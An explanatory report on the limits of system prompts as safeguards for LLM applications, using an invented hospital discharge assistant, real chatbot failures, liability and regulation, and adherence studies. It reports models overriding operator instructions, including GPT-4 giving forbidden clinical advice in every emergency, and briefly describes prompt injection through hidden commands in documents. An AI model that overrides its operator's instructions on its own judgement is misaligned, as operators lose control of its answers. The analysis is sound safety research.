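# How far a system prompt can keep a language model application safe, and what has to be added

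## What a prompt-configured application is and how its answers go wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains it on an enormous amount of writing, after which it can answer questions on almost any subject. Many organisations that want an assistant for one purpose use a general model without changing it. They write standing instructions in ordinary prose, called the system prompt, and often attach documents for the model to answer from. The application places the system prompt before every conversation, and the model processes it as text. The organisation that writes the system prompt and runs the application is the operator, and the people who type questions are the users.

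Take a hospital that builds a discharge assistant in this way. Patients who have gone home ask about wounds, tablets and appointments, and the assistant answers from the hospital's leaflets. The hospital and all its figures are invented. The assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, of which 9,300 are routine, 200 describe an emergency and 500 are out of scope, meaning that they concern something other than recovery from a hospital stay. Part of its system prompt runs:

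> You answer questions from patients who have recently left hospital. Use only the passages supplied. Never advise a patient to change the dose of a prescribed medicine. If a patient describes chest pain, trouble breathing or heavy bleeding, first tell them to call the emergency number. Decline questions unrelated to their recovery. Be brief and friendly.

The sentences on doses and on chest pain are safety instructions, which specify what the model must or must not say on a critical topic. The sentence about declining is a scope restriction, which limits the subjects or kinds of request that the application will answer. A safety-critical output is an answer that can lead to serious harm if it is wrong, incomplete or missing. Answers to the 200 emergencies are safety-critical, and so are many routine answers about tablets.

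### Where operators write the prompt

None of this takes programming. In *Empowering Educators to Build AI Chatbots in Health Professions Education*, Goh, Wang and colleagues (2026) guide teachers through the common no-code tools. The prompt box is labelled "Instructions" in ChatGPT's builder for custom GPTs, "System prompt" in Claude Projects and "Custom instructions" in Microsoft Copilot. Goh, Wang and colleagues advise teachers to state at least the chatbot's role, the knowledge it should draw on, the conventions of the conversation, what it should not do, and its tone. Teachers add documents by uploading them. The chatbots play patients for students to practise on, so a broken instruction does little harm. The guide still tells teachers to check in a pilot for faults such as a simulated patient who discloses too much, which its sample instructions forbid.

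The tools for building prompt-configured applications are changing. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* announces the end of custom GPTs on all plans and recommends replacing them with plugins, which can hold reusable instructions. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide last checked on 4 December 2026, gives 11 December as the date they stop running, with a later date for some enterprise customers. Google's counterpart, the Gem, became read-only on personal accounts on 17 November and is due to disappear a month later, as Siddiqui reported in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* (2026). Google is replacing Gems with skills, which are files of instructions that the assistant loads when a task needs them.

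Moving instructions from a system prompt to a skill can affect safety, because a system prompt is included in every conversation, whereas a skill has no effect until something loads it. In Gemini, the skill's short description helps the model determine when to activate it, according to Financial Express' *Google replaces Gemini Gems with Skills*. A safety instruction kept only in a skill may therefore never reach a model that would have followed it. An operator who makes this move needs to find out which instructions are present in every conversation.

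### One message, step by step

Suppose a patient six days out from a knee operation types, "My calf is swollen and I get out of breath on the stairs. Is that normal?" Together, these symptoms can mean that a blood clot has travelled to the lung.

The application first searches the leaflets, which it has already cut into short passages. It has converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the patient's message in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. Finding passages this way and placing them in the prompt for the model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation. Here the search might return a passage on swelling after knee surgery and another on climbing stairs with crutches, but miss the leaflet on clots.

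Next the application joins the system prompt, the passages, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text, with markers to show where each part begins. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), a taxonomy compiled largely from earlier research, describes how the older turns of a long conversation drop out of the window without any error appearing. If the patient mentioned the operation twenty messages ago, the model may answer without that information.

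The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer ends. If *x* stands for the whole joined text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of that answer is

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

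The safety instruction is just part of *x*, with no special status. Adding it makes answers that begin with the emergency number more likely, perhaps much more likely, but other answers remain possible. If 70% of answers to emergencies give the number without the instruction and 98% give it with the instruction (both figures are invented), expected failures over 200 emergencies a month fall from 60 to 4. The 98% is an adherence rate, the share of relevant answers that obey a given instruction. Real rates vary with the model, the instruction and its wording.

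Operators can often set the software to take the most probable token every time instead of drawing at random. This removes much of the variation between runs, though Vinay cites experiments in which repeated runs still diverged under supposedly deterministic conditions. The setting also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instruction. The next patient will describe the same symptoms in other words, which changes *x*, and the most probable answer to that text may omit the warning.

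### Instructions and hard rules

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system prompt instructions outrank those from users and documents. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce a 2024 scheme that gives the system message the highest privilege, followed by the user's message and then results from tools, such as web pages. In their example of a conflict, the system prompt overrides the user. This describes the aim of the training but overstates the result, because the ranking is itself a learned tendency and works through the same probabilities as everything else.

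David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this point about computer security in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A programmer can send a database its commands and the user's input separately, so that the database never executes the input as a command. A language model has no such separation; it only predicts the next token. He is worried about attackers who hide commands in documents, but the mechanism is the same for text written in good faith, such as the hospital's leaflets. If an old leaflet contains the sentence "For breathlessness, phone the ward between nine and five", that sentence enters the prompt alongside the safety instruction and pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

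A hard rule, by contrast, is a check by ordinary software that gives the same result every time for the same input. The hospital could add a few lines of code that search each message for "chest pain", "can't breathe" and thirty other phrases, and show the emergency number whenever one appears. Nothing in the leaflets or the rest of the conversation can override the check. Its weakness is that it only matches exact phrases. The patient with the swollen calf used none of them, so the rule fails to catch a dangerous case, which is called a missed case. Another patient, who only wants a fresh copy of the chest pain leaflet, triggers the rule, which is a false alarm.

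Security guidance still recommends hard rules where they can work. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to rely on system prompts for strict control of behaviour. It recommends enforcing critical controls, such as access rights, outside the model in a deterministic and auditable way, and it prefers independent inspection of the output to an instruction. Software can look up whether a user may open a record, but it has no equivalent table for checking whether an answer has played down a clot.

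So operators add other components around the model. A router screens each message before it reaches the model and decides whether to answer, decline or escalate it. Escalating means passing the case to a person or an emergency service instead of answering as usual. A checker inspects the finished answer before the user sees it. Either component can be a hard rule or a second language model. A judge model, a language model that grades another's answers, can catch meanings that a phrase list misses, but its verdicts are produced by the same kind of probabilistic process as the answers it grades.

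### What real system prompts contain

Operators seldom publish their prompts, so the best evidence comes from leaks. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four public collections into a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors (370 if near-duplicates are counted once). Of the 407, Anthropic had published 31, and the other 376 were leaked or reconstructed, and nobody can verify that those are complete. The researchers split each prompt into paragraph-like blocks, used a simple program to assign each block to one function based on its vocabulary, and counted the words.

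| Function of the block | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocol (how to search, edit a file, run code) | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and intellectual property | 2.1% |
| Marking off untrusted text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The most forceful language follows the same pattern. Of 4,725 lines with markers such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concern tool use and 56 concern harmful content. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values.

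The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact figures. In a trial on 48 blocks, the program chose the right function 35 times, and it was right four times out of six in each of the tool and safety categories. It also counts a mixed paragraph entirely under its main function, so a warning inside a paragraph about formatting is left out of the safety total. The corpus is also very different from the prompts a hospital would use, because 108 of its prompts belong to coding agents, where text about tools makes up more than 80% of the words.

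A system prompt can devote a smaller share of its words to safety and still contain more safety text. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's published prompt with the leaked one for five Claude models. The published prompts average 3,080 words, with 34.5% on safety policy, while the leaked prompts average 20,215 words, with 8.9% on safety policy. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 1,060 words on safety in the published prompts and 1,800 in the leaked ones.

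Neumann and colleagues use a corpus closer to what a small operator would write. Of their 1,309 prompts, 1,107 configure custom GPTs and average 2,841 characters. Over 40% of the text segments in these prompts deal with the assistant's role and identity, compared with over 25% in prompts for general-purpose products. The method differs too much to compare these figures with the 58% for tools, but these prompts also mostly describe a job.

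The word "configuration" describes what these prompts contain but misleads about how they work. Software applies a setting in a configuration file exactly, whereas a model may follow one line of a system prompt at the expense of another. Patsakis and colleagues found 286 files that ask for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 that both encourage and discourage asking clarifying questions. They ran no models and did not establish that these lines contradict each other in use. The discharge assistant's prompt has the same tension on a smaller scale, with "Be brief" two sentences after the instruction to include a warning.

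### Five failures

An answer from the discharge assistant can go wrong in five ways, and finding each one requires a different comparison. The examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statement: the answer contains something the operator has prohibited | A patient on blood thinners reports a nosebleed, and the assistant tells her to skip tonight's tablet | The answer with the prohibitions |
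| Omitted warning: the answer lacks something the case requires | The patient with the swollen calf learns that swelling is common and that he should raise the leg | The answer with the question |
| Claim absent from the sources | The leaflet covers only showering, and the assistant adds that swimming is fine after a week | The answer with the passages |
| Faithful copy of an outdated source | The assistant repeats a 2023 leaflet on when to restart a medicine, although the hospital has since changed the interval | The passages with current practice |
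| Answer outside the scope | A patient asks about sick pay and gets a confident account of employment law | The question with the scope restriction |

An answer is grounded if the supplied passages support every claim in it. The swimming advice is ungrounded, and models do add such claims even when given the right passage. The advice from the 2023 leaflet is grounded but wrong. Every sentence in the answer about the swollen calf may be true, so a test that checks only for false statements will pass it.

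The same failure can also have different causes. Vinay sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, its input, or the surrounding software. The missing warning about the clot could come from a search that missed the right leaflet, a conversation so long that it no longer included the operation, the model giving "Be brief" more weight than the safety instruction, or chance in how the model sampled its answer. A better-worded safety instruction might help with the last two, but it cannot supply a leaflet the search didn't find or update one from 2023.

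## Deciding which answers are critical and how often they may fail

Before the hospital writes or tests a safety instruction, it has to decide which answers are safety-critical and how many of them may go wrong. No operator can prevent every failure, and most failures aren't serious enough to justify trying. A patient who is told the wrong parking charge loses a little money, but one who is wrongly reassured about a swollen calf could die.

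The work starts with a list of topics on which an answer could cause serious harm. The nurses who answer the ward's telephone and the pharmacists who answer questions about tablets know these topics better than whoever writes the prompt. For each topic, they write down a harmful answer, in words a patient might read, and a harmful omission. The omission needs its own entry because a prohibition such as "Never advise a patient to change the dose" doesn't prevent it. They then rate the severity, estimate from call records how often the question comes up, and set the number of failures a month that the hospital would tolerate. The success rate the assistant must reach follows from how often the question comes up and how many failures are tolerated.

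Here is part of such a hazard table for the discharge assistant. All its figures are invented.

| Topic | Harmful answer | Harmful omission | Worst likely result | Questions a month | Failures tolerated | Success rate required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency symptoms | "Swelling is normal, rest the leg" | The emergency number | Death | 200 | 2 | 99% |
| Doses of prescribed medicines | "Skip tonight's tablet" | Advice to ask a pharmacist before stopping | Death or lasting injury | 600 | 3 | 99.5% |
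| Wound infection | "A fever is part of healing" | Advice to phone the ward the same day | Return to hospital | 900 | 18 | 98% |
| Sick pay | "Your employer has to keep paying you" | Referral to an adviser | Lost income | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Appointments | The wrong building | News that the clinic has moved | Missed appointment | 1,500 | 75 | 95% |

The hospital tolerates more failures on dose questions than on emergencies, but dose questions still need a higher success rate because patients ask them three times as often. The required rate rises with the number of questions, so a rate that was good enough at launch can become too low as use grows. With 400 emergencies a month, tolerating 2 failures requires a success rate of 99.5%.

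### From tolerated harm to a success rate

The tolerance of 2 missed emergencies a month should rest on an estimate of harm. Suppose that one in ten patients whose emergency the assistant misses delays seeking help because of the answer, and that one in five of those is seriously harmed (both fractions are invented). Each missed emergency then leads to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 serious harms on average. If the assistant handles 75% of the 200 monthly emergencies correctly, a rate borrowed from a Mayo Clinic study of postoperative care, it misses 50, and the expected harm is one patient a month. With 2 misses, it is 0.04 patients a month, or one about every two years.

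In general, if *N* is the number of cases a month, *h* the serious harm the hospital will accept and *q* the chance that a miss leads to such harm, the hospital can tolerate *m* = *h*/*q* misses and the required success rate is 1 − *m*/*N*. The least reliable of these inputs is *q*, which is usually a clinician's guess. If the true value is three times the guess, the hospital is accepting three times the harm it meant to. The assistant's effect also depends on what patients would have done without it. It may leave those who would have phoned a nurse worse off and those who would have phoned nobody better off.

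With 200 emergencies a month, a 99% success rate means an average of 2 misses a month. If cases fail independently, the assistant will miss more than 2 in about a third of months. To miss no more than 2 in 95% of months, it needs a success rate of about 99.6%. The hospital therefore has to say whether the 2 misses it tolerates are a monthly average or a monthly maximum.

Overall accuracy hides nearly all of this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant correctly handles 99% of routine questions and 98% of out-of-scope questions.

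| Type of question | Number | Correct, if it handles 75% of emergencies | Correct, if it handles 99% of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,300 | 9,207 | 9,207 |
| Out of scope | 500 | 490 | 490 |
| Emergency | 200 | 150 | 198 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,847 (98.47%) | 9,895 (98.95%) |

An assistant that harms a patient every month and one that does so every two years differ in accuracy by half a percentage point. Emergencies make up 2% of the questions, so an assistant that missed all 200 could still score 97%.

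False alarms need their own tolerance, because the easiest way to meet the target for emergencies is to send far too many patients to the emergency department. If the assistant sent 5% of the other 9,800 there, it would raise 490 false alarms a month, more than twice the number of real emergencies.

### Three chatbots that gave harmful advice

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered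 Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the cause of the error is unknown. The exchange took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot is unlikely to have been a language model configured by a prompt.

Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), originally gave only a limited set of prewritten replies, because its designers thought AI was not ready for these patients. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week through a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA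 took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told NEDA about the change, while Cass's founder said the contract covered it. Neither described what instructions, if any, the new feature had.

Maxwell remarked that the advice might sound benign to most people. A general list of dangerous topics would probably leave out calorie counts, so the people filling in a hazard table have to ask who will read the answers. Prewritten replies need the same scrutiny. Months earlier, another user had complained that Tessa steered her towards "healthy" snacks, and Cass's founder attributed the wording to the script. A leader of the team that designed Tessa denied writing it.

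New York City's chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, went live in September 2023. When reporters tested it in 2024, it told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city responded by adding disclaimers, correcting some answers and seemingly narrowing the range of questions the chatbot would take. A new mayor then marked it for closure to save money, and by 4 February 2026 it was offline.

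The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had said of the Air Canada case that government must not lose people's trust "even one time". That amounts to allowing no failures. No chatbot of this kind will meet that standard, and it gives testers no way to tell which versions are acceptable.

The city measured the chatbot's overall accuracy at above 95%. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputes this figure. The agency had divided by the number of recorded prompts. When the auditors divided by the number of questions asked, accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The agency also left out answers it had marked "Room for Improvement". It calculated negative ratings as a share of all responses and got about 2.25%,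 while the auditors calculated them as a share of the 70 ratings users had left and got 71%. None of these figures separates questions about legal duties from questions about rubbish collection, so even the auditors' better calculations do not measure how often the chatbot advised someone to break the law.

The auditors also found that the chatbot refused a question about business waste and then answered it in detail when they asked again. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could alter the outcome too. Some narrowing of the chatbot's scope may have gone too far. The agency's analysis listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had left 23 government-service questions unanswered. Neither the auditors nor The Markup describes the chatbot's system prompt, so the illegal advice may have come from a missing document, a badly worded instruction or the model itself.

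So none of the three is a confirmed case of a model disobeying a safety instruction. They are better evidence of which topics belong in a hazard table, including the operator's own refund policy, than of how reliable system prompts are.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that relying on it reasonably had caused a loss. The tribunal also rejected the argument that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site, since a customer has no reason to check one page against another. Similarly, a hospital should not expect to be excused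 for a wrong answer because it included a link to the right leaflet.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the tribunal considered whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and the airline offered no evidence of how it had kept the chatbot accurate. An operator with a dated hazard table, test results and a record of corrections would at least have some evidence to offer.

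Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues more broadly that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, so it should not escape liability by using software for the same job. A German court moved in a similar direction when it held Google responsible for an AI overview in its search results that falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, according to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). Because Google was publishing its own model's answers rather than running a prompt-configured advice service as an outside operator, the case offers little guidance on how a court would divide blame between a hospital and its model supplier.

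The Tessa dispute shows why the contract should settle that division in advance. At a minimum, it should require the supplier to announce any change that lets the system produce new kinds of answers, and allow the operator to refuse it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also treats software as a product. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence.

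### Medical device rules

If the hospital is in the United States, it must check whether its assistant is legally a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, its recommendations must go to a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently. The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

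The discharge assistant therefore falls outside the exemption if it gives a patient any recommendation about treatment. Giving it to nurses instead would not fully solve the problem, because software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. The FDA considers that a professional making such a decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. In one of its examples, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk for a clinician, but it would oversee the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

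Software that counts as a device does not always need approval, because under other policies the FDA does not regulate some low-risk functions. The guidance is non-binding, but the statute behind it is binding. An operator cannot rely on a system prompt instruction against device-like advice, because models gave such advice anyway in tests that the physician Gary Weissman described to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

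Rules written specifically for generative AI are still some way off. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper for comment, and by November it had received hundreds of responses (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The paper, which imposes no duties, proposes to rank functions by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The harm criterion corresponds to the severity column of the hazard table. The independence criterion would rank "Call the emergency number now" above a general paragraph on blood clots. The paper also raises safety concerns about both too little and too much escalation, which supports setting a tolerance for false alarms. The agency also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor"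 makes an answer any less directive (Mondaq, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*).

In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an outside body. The AI Act of 2024 also classifies an AI system that needs such an assessment as high-risk, with duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It separately lists triage of emergency patients as high-risk.

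The AI Act also places the duties of a provider on anyone who gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A provider, under the Act, is whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under their own name. A hospital could therefore take on these duties by writing a system prompt that gives the system a high-risk purpose. Amendments can change the classes and starting dates, so operators need to check the current text of both laws.

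### Failure rates in functional safety standards

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Rule 11 gives a maximum failure rate. Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants do use such limits. Their basic standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high. Each level limits how often the function may fail, and the limit depends on how often the function has to act.

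| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The invented hospital's assistant faces 200 emergencies in a month of about 730 hours, or 0.274 an hour, which puts it in the right-hand column. To reach even SIL 1, it would have to miss fewer than 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.274 of them, or about 1 in 27,000. That limit allows about one missed emergency in eleven years, whereas the hospital was prepared to accept 2 a month. This stricter reading is the correct one because the standard counts demands on the system as a whole. If it instead counted demands from a single patient, who may need the warning only once, a 99% success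 rate would resemble the bottom level in the left-hand column, and 75% would still fall short of every level.

There is a good case for holding language models to such numbers. A failed safeguard is just as deadly to the patient with the clot when it is a sentence in a prompt. The method also makes designers name each safety function and set a separate target for it, which they can avoid doing if they use only an overall accuracy score.

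The first difficulty is proving that failures are rare enough. With no failures in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate of 1 in 27,000 would therefore take about 82,000 emergencies in a row without a miss, or 34 years of the hospital's traffic. Showing that the system catches 99% of emergencies takes about 300. The evidence can also become outdated, because many products depend on another company's AI technology, which may change after release, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. The FDA is considering a different approach, modelled on how hospitals evaluate and credential clinicians, and may accept more uncertainty before release if it can monitor products more closely afterwards.

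Strict limits also have drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its members have money at stake, but the point holds for a patient who would otherwise have asked nobody.

A deeper objection is that IEC 61508's failure rates describe hardware that breaks at random. For software, the standard instead prescribes methods for specifying, designing and testing it, which become more demanding with each level. Those methods can give the hospital good reason to believe that its phrase list will run every time, but not that the list will catch the patient with the swollen calf. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with the situation. An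 emergency missed by a language model is usually a hazard of this kind, so the hospital has no basis for claiming a SIL for the model, though it can still use the hazard table and a separate target for each function.

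## How far models obey safety instructions, and what better wording changes

The hospital's hazard table requires the assistant to give the emergency warning in 99% of emergencies, and the easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the system prompt. How often the model obeys that sentence depends on the rest of the text. The patient may ask for something that conflicts with the instruction, or the instruction may forbid help that the model was trained to give. It may also be one of twenty instructions, or appear forty messages before the question. Researchers have tested all these situations, mostly one at a time.

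### When the user asks for something else

Suppose the patient with the swollen calf adds, "Just tell me yes or no." His request for a one-word answer conflicts with the system prompt, which requires a warning. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in their simplest form. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory formatting rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the two rules, which gave 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 test cases. A second version of each case placed the same conflict in longer, more realistic text.

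The six models followed a rule in 75% to 91% of cases when it was the only one they received. When rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule far less often, with averages from 9.6% for a small Qwen model from Alibaba to 45.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o was better than GPT-4o mini at following a single rule but slightly worse when rules conflicted, at 40.8%.

Only 0.1% to 20.3% of answers, depending on the model, acknowledged the conflict, so a user would usually have no sign that the model had not followed one of the instructions.

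Geng and colleagues also found that all six models tended to use lower case rather than capitals and to write more sentences rather than fewer, whichever rule had priority. An instruction that matches such a tendency will appear to work well even if the model would have behaved that way without it. To learn what a safety instruction contributes, the hospital has to run the same questions without it.

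Some social cues had more influence than the position of the rule. The researchers put both rules in a single user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to 90% of surveyed experts and the other to a minority. Among GPT-4o mini's answers that satisfied exactly one rule, 77.8% followed the expert majority, compared with 47.5% that followed the system prompt in the earlier test. A patient who writes "all the nurses told me this is normal" may therefore weaken a safety instruction without meaning to, though the researchers didn't test that sentence.

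The study covered only single messages and formatting rules, such as the length of a blog post, where breaking a rule harms nobody. Its rates are therefore not estimates for emergency warnings. The models also date from 2024, although the paper appeared in 2026.

### When the instruction withholds help

A model may break a safety instruction even when the user doesn't contradict it. Developers train models to be useful, and an instruction to withhold something useful works against that training. In the preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested such an instruction on May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The figures below come from the preprint. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), reached the same general conclusion.

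Their instruction told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and did not count as a medical device. To keep that status, the model had to follow two rules based on the FDA's criteria. It could only provide information that supported a health professional, and its advice could not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The instruction cited a specific diagnosis or treatment as an example of a breach, especially in a time-critical decision about a severe illness.

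The researchers wrote scenarios for five clinical settings, each with an emergency: cardiac arrest in cardiology, sepsis in family medicine, anaphylaxis in immunology, acute stroke in neurology and opioid overdose in psychiatry. In each setting, the model received a question about preventive care, then the emergency, and then a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

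| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the instruction | Llama 3 answers that broke the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% (25 of 25) | 52% (13 of 25) |
| Plea from the intern | 80% (20 of 25) | 36% (9 of 25) |

The plea was meant to provoke more breaches, but it produced fewer. Differences of this size may be chance, since each cell has 25 answers based on only five different emergencies. The difference between the first two rows is too large to be chance. Both models followed the instruction when little was at stake, but one stopped following it entirely when a patient was dying.

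Llama 3 had a clean record on preventive care, but in four of those answers it began to give forbidden advice before an apology replaced the text. A checker outside the model seems to have made the replacement, although Weissman and colleagues do not identify the cause.

The test may also understate what a real system prompt can do. The researchers reset GPT-4 by starting a new chat and Llama 3 by opening a private browser window, so they probably typed the instruction as an ordinary first message. Training a model to prioritize system prompts over user messages does not train it to prioritize one user message over another.

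Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. GPT-4 recommended calling the emergency services in all five emergencies, epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone for the overdose. But the preprint's table of selected recommendations lists "Give aspirin" for Llama 3 under anaphylaxis, stroke and overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, so either the table contains an error or the researchers judged the advice too leniently.

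If the verdict on GPT-4 is right, full obedience would have been worse for the patients, because an obedient model would have withheld the epinephrine and the naloxone. Patients would have received better care from a product that broke its operator's rules in every emergency. An adherence rate measures only whether answers follow an instruction, which may be wrong for the case.

The experiment does not show that models can be relied on to break only the bad instructions. In the sepsis scenario, GPT-4 also suggested drawing fluid from the abdomen and giving intravenous antibiotics, both of which require a trained clinician. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it broke the rule because it had identified the rule as harmful. It may have done so simply because its training encourages it to answer questions, and it might do the same when the instruction is all that protects a patient from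 bad advice.

The discharge assistant's prompt contains one instruction to withhold help and one to give it. The first is "Never advise a patient to change the dose of a prescribed medicine", and Weissman and colleagues' result suggests it may fail often. Obeying it can also do harm. A patient whose lips swell after his first antibiotic tablet, and who asks whether to take the next one, needs to hear that he should not take it and should call for help. The hospital should write that exception into the prompt. The second instruction, to give the emergency number, asks for something GPT-4 did unprompted, so the 100% figure does not predict how often that instruction will fail.

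### Many instructions and long conversations

Models also break instructions even when nothing conflicts with them. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 guardrails (instructions with a clear pass or fail). Each guardrail told the model to output a certain text under a certain condition. The researchers then sent messages that met the conditions and checked the answers with simple software, repeating this 100 times for each number of guardrails. None of the messages was hostile or contradicted the prompt, and the conversations were short. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and two reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. All five did reasonably well with a few guardrails, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose towards 20.

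If a pass requires the model to obey every guardrail, part of such a fall comes simply from adding more instructions. A model that obeys each of *k* instructions with probability *p*, independently of the others, obeys all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. At *p* = 0.95, that is 77% for five instructions and 36% for twenty. A result near zero means that *p* was well below 0.95 in the longest prompts. This effect is smaller for the hospital, because a typical message triggers only one or two of its safety instructions.

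Real prompts have enough guardrails for this to matter. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 in prompts from OpenAI's store of custom GPTs and from a similar free service, HuggingChat. The excerpt above from the discharge assistant's prompt has four, not counting "Be brief and friendly", which is too vague to check a response against. If the hospital adds an instruction after every complaint, the prompt could soon have twenty.

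For a more realistic test, the researchers edited 14 real system prompts and wrote 239 user messages that either fitted the guardrails or clashed with them. In one message, a user asked an assistant meant for sales emails to write to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the email. Adding a list of banned words to a prompt made the cases considerably harder for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B they compared. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the researchers' grading on 94% of a sample of 134 answers.

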